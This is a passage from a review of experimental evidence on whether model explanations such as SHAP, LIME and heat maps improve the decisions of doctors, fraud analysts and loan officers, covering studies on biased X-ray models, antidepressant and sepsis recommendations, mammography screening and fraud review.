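Many medical studies of explanations measure what doctors think of them instead of how well doctors decide. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, for instance, 12 cardiologists read heartbeat reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey asked for opinions of ready-made examples, so it does not show whether the reports would help cardiologists diagnose patients more accurately.

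In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, but hardly changed their accuracy. The average scores rose by less than these percentages suggest, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to just under 7.0 for trust. The larger percentages appear to be averages of the percentage change for each image, which are biased upwards because a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 counts as only 50%.

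An increase in doctors' confidence helps patients only if it is larger for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones. A doctor who becomes surer of every diagnosis may be less likely to ask for a second opinion when one is needed.

Explanations don't reliably increase trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four found higher trust with explanations, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. The sonographers became slightly more confident with explanations, but their trust in the model did not rise. Over the whole experiment, their comfort with using such a model in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

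A more direct way to measure acceptance is to see how far people move towards the model's answer. Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice, which is

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

If a sonographer first says 20 weeks, the model says 24 and the sonographer settles on 23, the weight is 3/4, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the person adopted it completely. The average was 0.65 with the prediction and 0.71 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A higher weight is an improvement only when the model's estimate is better than the person's own, so this measure can't replace a measure of accuracy.

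Preferences can also mislead designers about whether doctors understand an explanation, because people can prefer one kind of explanation to the alternatives and still misread it. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP best of three kinds of explanation, although none met all their needs. Yet *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views, reports that many staff found SHAP values and charts difficult to interpret.

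### Evidence from practice

Answering this question in the operating theatre would take a prospective trial, one that follows patients from the moment doctors start using a system, comparing predictions with and without explanations. Wang and colleagues found no such trial when they searched for research on explainable prediction in anaesthesia from January 2018 to March 2026. They also found no prospective trial showing that explained recommendations improve patients' outcomes. Their search was not exhaustive, but they would probably have found a large trial of this kind. In 2017, Lundberg and colleagues had called for trials of Prescience in live surgery.

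Research often stops at an accurate model and a sensible explanation, without testing whether they help doctors. Wang and colleagues describe a model that predicts lung complications after surgery, developed with data from 10,284 patients aged 65 or over. It predicted much better than an established risk score (AUC 0.88 versus about 0.5). A simplified version of the model is available as a web tool. SHAP ranked three features of mechanical ventilation highest, all of which the anaesthetist can adjust. The ranking gives doctors a promising idea of what to change, but a trial would have to show that changing those settings because of the explanation prevents complications.

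Researchers disagree about whether doctors need explanations to use a model. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, argues that surgeons can't reasonably act on a risk estimate they can't question. Wang and colleagues point to two counterexamples. The Bispectral Index turns brain signals into a score for the depth of anaesthesia, and the Hypotension Prediction Index warns of low blood pressure. Anaesthetists use both even though the manufacturers don't disclose the formulas, and randomised trials have shown that the second reduces the total time patients spend with low blood pressure.

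These devices show that doctors will act on an unexplained number if trials support it. But because the calculations were secret, anaesthetists had to discover through experience that the drug ketamine raises the Bispectral Index and that electrical activity in the muscles can distort it. An explanation that revealed such weaknesses earlier could be valuable even if it never improved decisions on average.

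Even a useful prediction may change few decisions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes a study in which British general practitioners saw a cancer risk score while deciding whether to refer patients. In 26% of cases the score changed how inclined they were to refer, but it reversed the decision in only 3%. The changed decisions followed clinical guidelines more closely. If an explanation can improve only some of these few decisions, a trial needs very many patients to detect its effect.

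*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

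The radiologists saw a risk score for each examination and, when the score was high, marks around suspicious areas. The marks work somewhat like a local explanation because they show which parts of the image raised concern, but they don't show why. The score also determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

The trial therefore tested the scores, the marks and the division of work together, in real screening and with real cancers as the outcome. It is much stronger evidence for AI support than any of the replay tests, but it can't show whether the marks contributed to the gain. Testing that would require another group of women whose radiologists had the same scores and division of work, but no marks on the images.

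## Do explanations help doctors notice that a model is wrong?

There is little experimental evidence so far that explanations help doctors notice when a model is wrong. Doctors who see a wrong prediction with an explanation do about as badly as those who see the prediction alone. Doctors do reject a good deal of bad advice, but they seem to recognise it from their own medical knowledge.

### A flaw in plain view

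Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw nine cases, first two without a model, then six with one, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

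In the six cases with a model, the researchers used a reasonably accurate model for three and models they had deliberately trained to be biased for the other three. The biased pneumonia model, for example, had learned to predict age instead of pneumonia, so it gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see a heat map over each chest X-ray, marking the areas that most influenced the prediction. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

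Without any model, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. With a model, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Clinicians saw | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 61.7% (−11.3 points) |
| Prediction and heat map | 77.4% (+4.4 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped somewhat, but even recovering 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have.

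Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. One map marks the collarbones, ribs and spine of a patient without pneumonia and leaves the lungs blank, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. In the heart failure example in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the explanation highlighted body fat.

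To catch the error, a clinician must understand that the coloured areas show what the model used, realise that those areas contain no evidence of pneumonia, and then discard the prediction and diagnose the patient unaided. The heat map makes this harder because it shows which areas the model used but not what information it took from them. The bones affected the prediction because low bone density is a sign of old age, but the heat map does not indicate age. Even a written list with age at the top might not have revealed that the model had learned to predict age instead of disease, because old age does make pneumonia more likely.

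The experiment recorded clinicians' diagnoses but not their reasoning, so it can't show at which step most of them failed. It was also an online survey of clinicians who were younger than average. Radiologists, who work with X-rays regularly, might have learned more from the heat maps.

### Reasons for the wrong antidepressant

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested written explanations rather than heat maps with 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose an antidepressant for 17 patient descriptions. Five descriptions came with no recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0).

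The recommendations were invented, which let the researchers pair good and bad ones with the same four types of explanation: none, an empty statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes, four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly driven the prediction, or prescribing rules relevant to the patient. One such rule favours sedating drugs for people who can't sleep. The average scores were:

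| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty statement | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. Bad recommendations lowered their scores, but the drop was statistically significant on its own only when the recommendation came with facts from the history, the format closest to a feature attribution. The four scores in the right-hand column did not differ significantly from one another, so it is safer to conclude that these facts did not protect the clinicians from bad advice than that they made it more harmful.

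Explanations that list facts about the patient may not help doctors notice a bad recommendation, because the facts are true whether or not the drug is suitable. One of the bad recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. Four correct facts about that patient can make the recommendation look carefully considered without drawing attention to blood pressure. A prescribing rule at least gives the doctor something to check against the record. The clinicians' score for bad advice was highest with the rules, though the difference may be chance.

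The clinicians were about equally confident whether they received good advice, bad advice or none. They rated bad recommendations as slightly less useful than good ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), but the type of explanation did not significantly affect these ratings.

Good recommendations hardly helped the clinicians in this study. Following every recommendation would have earned a score of 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 both with and without advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those with no familiarity. Because so many clinicians ignored the advice, the experiment had limited power to show how explanations affect people who take it seriously.

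### Where intensive-care doctors look

Intensive-care doctors face a harder kind of decision, because for many patients nobody knows the best treatment. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 doctors each prescribed both for 16 patients. For some patients they had no help, for others they saw what other doctors had prescribed, and for the rest they saw an AI's suggested doses, with or without a list of the most important features.

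Fluid doses differed from unaided prescriptions for the same patients by an average of 90 ml an hour with the plain suggestion and 85 ml with the explained one. Vasopressor doses differed by the same amount in both conditions. The explanation therefore made the advice no more persuasive. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than others did. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. This could mean that the model is bad or that the features reflect a real pattern doctors have not noticed, and doctors cannot tell which from the list.

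The same group's next experiment added deliberately dangerous advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctors examined the data, stated their own doses, and then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations: the features that mattered most, the predicted change in mortality, the margin by which the recommended dose beat the alternatives, and the most influential past cases. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

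The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. This is a far better result than in the X-ray study, and because explanations were on the screen throughout, it might look like evidence that they help.

The eye-tracking data suggests the opposite. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where the doctors looked, using glasses that produced usable recordings for half of them. These doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference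 that could be due to chance. They also didn't turn back to the chart or the monitor to work out what had gone wrong. They had just chosen a dose themselves, so they could probably see from the number alone that the AI's was dangerous.

The study, with 19 doctors, was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. A doctor can also look at a chart without using it, or understand it at a glance. Because the advice always came with explanations, the experiment can't show how many unsafe doses the doctors would have stopped without them.

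The recordings give another reason to distrust questionnaires. A doctor's rating of an explanation's usefulness did not match how often that doctor looked at it, for any of the four explanations. The past cases drew the most attention relative to their size on the screen, but doctors rated them the least useful.

### Mistakes that look plausible

Many of a model's mistakes are harder to recognise than an extreme dose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5%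 when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The radiologists saw no explanations, so these figures show how much explanations could improve accuracy when a suggestion is wrong, even for very experienced radiologists.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that distinguished correct from incorrect advice. In these studies, incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, though experts were less likely to follow it. In *Just Following AI Orders*, people chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Their choices were unbiased without advice, but recommendations from a biased algorithm swayed both clinicians and laypeople.

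Language models can now write a fluent argument for any diagnosis, including a wrong one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases using a language model's list of possible diagnoses. Less experienced physicians improved markedly, but specialists did not. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and adding its step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. The physicians who benefit most from the model's good answers are also the least able to notice its errors, because they know too little about rare diseases to check its reasoning.

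*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why such studies need a comparison group. In this 2026 experiment, an AI listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses while the physician was still asking questions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of cases among physicians who saw the suggestion and 40.4% among those who could not, because some cases are misleading for both physicians and models. The simulation suggests that seeing the wrong answer added about 16 percentage points rather than 57, and even that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09).

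Clinicians sometimes accept a recommendation they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. An explanation that only makes a clinician uneasy may change a trust score without changing the treatment. The paper contrasts this result with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind, so the nurses' acceptance rate is a poor guide to how specialists respond to AI advice in familiar work.

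### The case against explaining single predictions

Two papers from 2021 argued that results like these should be expected. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, notes that a heat map over part of a lung shows which area influenced the model, but not whether the model responded to a sign of pneumonia or to some irrelevant property of the image. Doctors assume it responded to whatever they would have looked for themselves, so a sensible-looking map reassures them without good reason.

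Second, they argue that explanations can themselves be wrong. If an explanation looks strange, the doctor can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong. They conclude that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about one patient, and that doctors and patients should rely on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from other hospitals. We likewise accept some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

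Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen make a related argument in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They distinguish models simple enough for people to follow from complex models whose explanations are added afterwards. A second algorithm produces these explanations by finding reasons that fit the complex model's outputs, but the complex model did not use those reasons to make its predictions. They argue that such explanations give doctors little more than a feeling of understanding. They want regulators to focus less on explanations and more on whether a system is safe and effective when people use it, which for some systems means clinical trials.

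This objection applies to some methods more than others. LIME fits a second, simpler model, which can fit badly. TreeExplainer computes its attributions directly from the trees, so it has no second model that could be unfaithful. But the critics' main conclusion holds even when an attribution is perfectly faithful. If a biased model gives a patient a high risk of pneumonia because of age, a faithful explanation will list age, and the doctor still has to know whether age deserves that much weight in this case.

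Testing can also show where a model tends to fail, so that the software can withhold predictions there and doctors don't have to spot those mistakes themselves. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians, who worked alone, with all of a model's predictions, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and added some errors to make the filter more realistic. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians missed more cases of disease.

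### What explanations can still do

Explanations can reveal errors that testing misses. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* describes a model that estimates the risk of death for patients with pneumonia to help doctors decide whom to admit. The model has learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in its training data because the hospital sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved them. A doctor who used the score to send such patients home would deprive them of the treatment that made their risk look low.

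An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this flaw. If the test patients come from hospitals that treat asthma in the same way, the model's predictions for them will be correct. But anyone who knows the disease will see the problem at once in an explanation that lists asthma as a protective factor. Explanations work best in cases like this, where the reason given is a named fact and every doctor knows that the model has its effect backwards. Those conditions were missing in the X-ray study.

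It also suggests that developers are better placed than doctors to use explanations. A developer can compare hundreds of explanations, ask specialists about the odd ones and retrain the model before any patient is at risk, whereas a doctor sees one explanation at a time, with a patient waiting. A developer would have seen straight away from the heat maps in Jabbour's experiment that the pneumonia model was relying on bones. Jabbour recommends looking for biased behaviour before a model goes into use. Ghassemi and colleagues also accept this role for explanations, so the two sides disagree mainly about using them at the bedside.

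Another defence of explanations is that doctors can use them to weigh a model's advice against information the model lacks, even if the explanations don't settle whether the model is right. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) observed 24 intensive-care clinicians thinking aloud as they treated four sepsis patients, first without AI, then with a recommendation, then with a SHAP chart added, and finally with a ranking of alternative treatments in place of the chart. The researchers picked moments when the AI disagreed with what most doctors had done.

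Of the 24 clinicians, seven ignored the AI, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three followed it either completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were. The other twelve might accept only part of a recommendation or adjust it, for instance by giving the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by giving the drug later. Eleven of the 24 said they would next collect information that the system lacked, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds or by using ultrasound. Several also wanted to see how ill the patient looked.

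One clinician's reaction shows how an explanation could help doctors notice that a model is wrong. The clinician had assumed that the advice was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, but noticed that the chart did not include it. A doctor who learns that the model may have overlooked an important measurement knows what to check. Inferring this from the chart is risky, though, because the chart listed only the five strongest features, and the model might also have used the pressure.

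Another clinician rejected a recommendation because the chart didn't show why low blood urea nitrogen should call for fluids rather than vasopressors. The system sorts patients into 750 groups and then recommends the treatment with the best estimated results for the group. The SHAP values in the chart explained only why a patient belonged to a group, so they couldn't show why the treatment suited that group.

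The SHAP chart's measured effects were mostly on clinicians' opinions of the AI. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart than with the recommendation alone, and said it did more for their confidence. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version of the recommendation they saw, compared with 33% when they saw none. The clinicians did negotiate with the AI's recommendations, but they drew mostly on their own knowledge to do so.

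A larger experiment by some of the same researchers supports that reading. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians six complex cases in which an AI's advice was often poor. Following it every time would have led to the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who got less prescriptive advice. The researchers think a simple recommendation, even a poor one, prompted physicians to reconsider the case. If so, doctors can question a model's advice effectively without seeing its reasons.

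Explanations might help more if readers could check them directly. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports that explanations designed for verification encourage people to go back to the chest X-ray, whereas the doctors in the sepsis simulation did not go back to their charts. Rechecking the evidence is necessary, but a person can do it and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

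### The American rule on independent review

US law relies on doctors' ability to question software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so escapes the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- it works with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
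- it gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance gives details on the fourth condition. According to the University of Michigan article, the agency wants the logic to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning. In the 2022 version, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its method, the data behind it and the test results, which is much more than a list of attributions. The agency also treats urgent decisions as unsuitable because the doctor has no time for a review. It relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, but it can't drop the condition of independent review because that condition is in the statute.

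The experiments differ in how closely they match the software this rule exempts. Jabbour's models analyze X-rays, so they would count as devices regardless of their explanations. Dosing advice for a patient with falling blood pressure is probably too urgent to be exempt. The antidepressant study comes closest to exempt software, since it involved written records, no emergency and a specialist who had time to think. In that study, showing clinicians the facts behind a bad recommendation did not help them reject it. This result does not support the rule's assumption, though one online experiment with invented recommendations can't settle the matter.

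The better results in the sepsis studies came from doctors who had their own basis for judgement, either because they had examined the data and chosen a dose before seeing the AI's or because they knew what they would check at the bedside. This is independent review in the ordinary sense, and it depends more on the doctor's knowledge than on what the software displays. A junior doctor or a generalist may be unable to do it, however complete the display is.

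A developer can meet the fourth condition by making the basis of a recommendation available, without showing that anyone can use that basis to find a mistake. The FDA could ask for that evidence. The developer would give typical users a set of recommendations that includes known errors, show the basis to half of the users, and count how many errors and how many good recommendations each half rejects.

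## Do explanations help analysts and loan officers check financial models?

Adding explanations to the model's score has not improved fraud analysts' decisions, and in the more realistic of two experiments it made the analysts slower. The evidence from lending is more favourable. In a field experiment at a microloan company, loan officers did better than the model when they had both explanations and much more information about applicants, but not when they had only one of the two.

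### A decision in about a minute

At the online merchant described in the first section, software decides about 85% of payments by itself. Most of the rest fall in the range where the model is least certain. An analyst has about a minute to review each of these and works only from the record. Normally, only a senior colleague would contact the customer, after the analyst passes the payment on.

Loan officers often have more information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose officers interview small-business borrowers and then confirm or overrule a model's recommendation. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers use striking facts as red flags that show where to ask further questions. An attribution could serve the same purpose by pointing an officer to the facts behind a high risk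 score.

These reviews matter more as more firms use models. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of 196 UK financial firms in an October 2026 survey use AI. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that in the same month the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates such firms, listed meaningful rather than box-ticking human oversight as good practice.

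### The first fraud experiment

Jesus and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 past payments from the merchant's uncertain range. The analysts judged 200 from the payment data alone and 200 with the score from the merchant's working model. They then judged 300 with each of three explanation methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which uses the Saabas shortcut. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised suspicion of fraud and in green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or reject them.

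| Analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

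The score made the analysts a quarter faster but lowered their accuracy to about that of a coin toss. The drop was significant only at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08). With explanations, accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher than with the score alone, but these gains were not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of about 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of this size.

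Analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods, although the methods often gave different reasons. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter of their listed features, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter about half. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features and listed the same one for 90% of payments, which may be why the analysts liked it least. Analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter. If analysts do about equally well with quite different reasons, which reasons are listed may not matter much to their decisions.

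### The same analysts in a more realistic test

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and the same merchant, using payments the analysts had not seen. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass doubtful payments to a senior colleague, and used 500 payments per condition. They added two sham explanations. One listed model features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number.

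| Analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Honest payments rejected | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
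| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points instead of lowering it by 11. None of the explanations produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone on any measure of decision quality.

The analysts made about the same decisions with sham explanations as with real ones. They did notice that something was wrong with the sham ones, reporting less confidence and rating the information as much poorer. They said they were sure of a decision 24% of the time with the score alone, and with real explanations this rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. The merchant lost the most revenue with LIME, though that difference may be due to chance.

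Analysts caught fewer frauds in all five explanation conditions than with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten points could be chance. The gap could also come from the fixed order of the stages, since the analysts approved more payments as the experiment went on. A larger test should first check whether explanations make analysts miss more fraud, because missed fraud is the costliest mistake.

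### Which design choices changed the conclusions

The fraud rate is the obvious suspect, because it determines how much each kind of error counts towards accuracy. We can check this by keeping the analysts' error rates from each experiment and changing only the mix of honest and fraudulent payments:

| Analysts saw | First experiment, 50% fraud | First experiment, recalculated for 15% | Second experiment, 15% fraud | Second experiment, recalculated for 50% |
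|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% | 65.0% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% | 63.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 64.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% | 65.4% |

The first paper's main finding, that analysts decide best from the data alone, depends on its artificial mix of fraudulent and honest payments. At the real fraud rate, analysts would have done better in all three explanation conditions than with the data alone, because they rejected fewer honest payments when they saw explanations.

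But the mix doesn't explain the reversal for the score. At either fraud rate, analysts who saw only the score did worst in the first experiment and beat the data-only condition in the second, so they must have responded to the score differently. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual number of frauds in the first experiment clashed with what the analysts expected from their work. By the second experiment, the analysts also had more practice and could pass on payments they were unsure about. Chance may also have played a part, since the first experiment's score condition had only 200 payments. Because several things changed at once, the two experiments can't show which mattered.

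Counting money instead of correct decisions also changed the picture. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the consequences of each decision from the merchant's data and conversations with the analysts. For a payment of $100:

- approving an honest customer is worth $400, made up of the sale and $300 in later purchases;
- rejecting an honest customer costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases;
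- approving a fraud costs $300, including charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

The revenue lost is the total cost of the mistakes divided by what the merchant would earn from perfect decisions:

revenue lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest payments rejected) / (4 × value of all honest payments).

Approving every payment would be correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. It would also lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than in any condition, if honest and fraudulent payments have the same average value. Among the tested conditions, LIME had the same problem on a smaller scale, with the highest accuracy but also the largest loss. The score improved accuracy almost entirely because analysts rejected fewer honest customers. That mistake costs less than approving fraud, so the loss fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%. None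 of the differences in revenue were statistically significant, even when the researchers tried other costs.

The time results also depend on an assumption, because the averages include a ten-minute penalty for every payment an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The score cut the share of such payments from 5.9% to 2.2%. That reduction accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved, and the analysts themselves worked only about six seconds faster.

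SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision and TreeInterpreter added 14, both statistically significant increases. About ten seconds of each increase came from the analysts' own work rather than the penalty. The experiment itself may have caused some of the extra time, because at least some analysts checked the listed facts against the payment data, which they might not have time to do in their normal work.

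### Is the researchers' own summary right?

Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the second experiment, write that none of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the prediction alone. This is correct for the second experiment but needs a qualification for the first, where accuracy was higher with every method than with the score alone, though not reliably so.

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to the explanations. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments' results therefore differ less on explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, and differ mainly on whether the score helps.

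Both results come from the same three people, so they aren't independent. These three were the merchant's entire team for this work, but the sample provides little evidence about other companies. The analysts also used explanations differently. One worked faster by ignoring them once they stopped making sense, while another read and double-checked each one. The experiment gave the analysts no feedback on their mistakes, which they would have received regularly at work, so it can't show whether analysts learn to use explanations over time.

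Chen and Talwalkar also describe a cheaper test in which a second model replaces the analyst and learns to detect fraud from the payment data, the score and the explanation. Its results agreed with those of the experiment, but a test without human analysts can't show whether explanations help a person with limited time.

### Why the score dominates

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, examined more closely how people weigh the evidence about an alert. Their 159 participants were mostly students, and the alerts did not concern fraud. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values added.

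The students were right 59% of the time before they saw the SHAP values and 61% afterwards. The difference was not significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. This is stronger evidence against a large effect than a nonsignificant result from a study too small to detect one. The SHAP values also did not noticeably change the mental effort the students reported. A second experiment, in which 57 participants judged predictions about school mathematics grades, also found no significant effect on accuracy, but it ruled out an effect less firmly.

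The explanations did change what people paid attention to. In the case of one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned the number of absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. Some students also used the explanations to question the model, as designers hope. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered the model's estimate of a person's chance of having a high income, thought this made no sense, and mentally adjusted the score.

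Yet in their written reflections, the students cited the model's confidence score more than anything except the facts of the case. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying because such scores are often badly calibrated. For example, a model may be right in only 60% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. SHAP values can't reveal that problem, because they show how each feature contributed to the score without checking the score against actual outcomes.

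### Errors of omission in credit decisions

An explanation may help people with some kinds of error and hinder them with others. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the FCA, tested this with 8,860 UK adults. They imagined themselves as applicants and judged five credit decisions, three of which were wrong. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't show how trained credit staff would behave.

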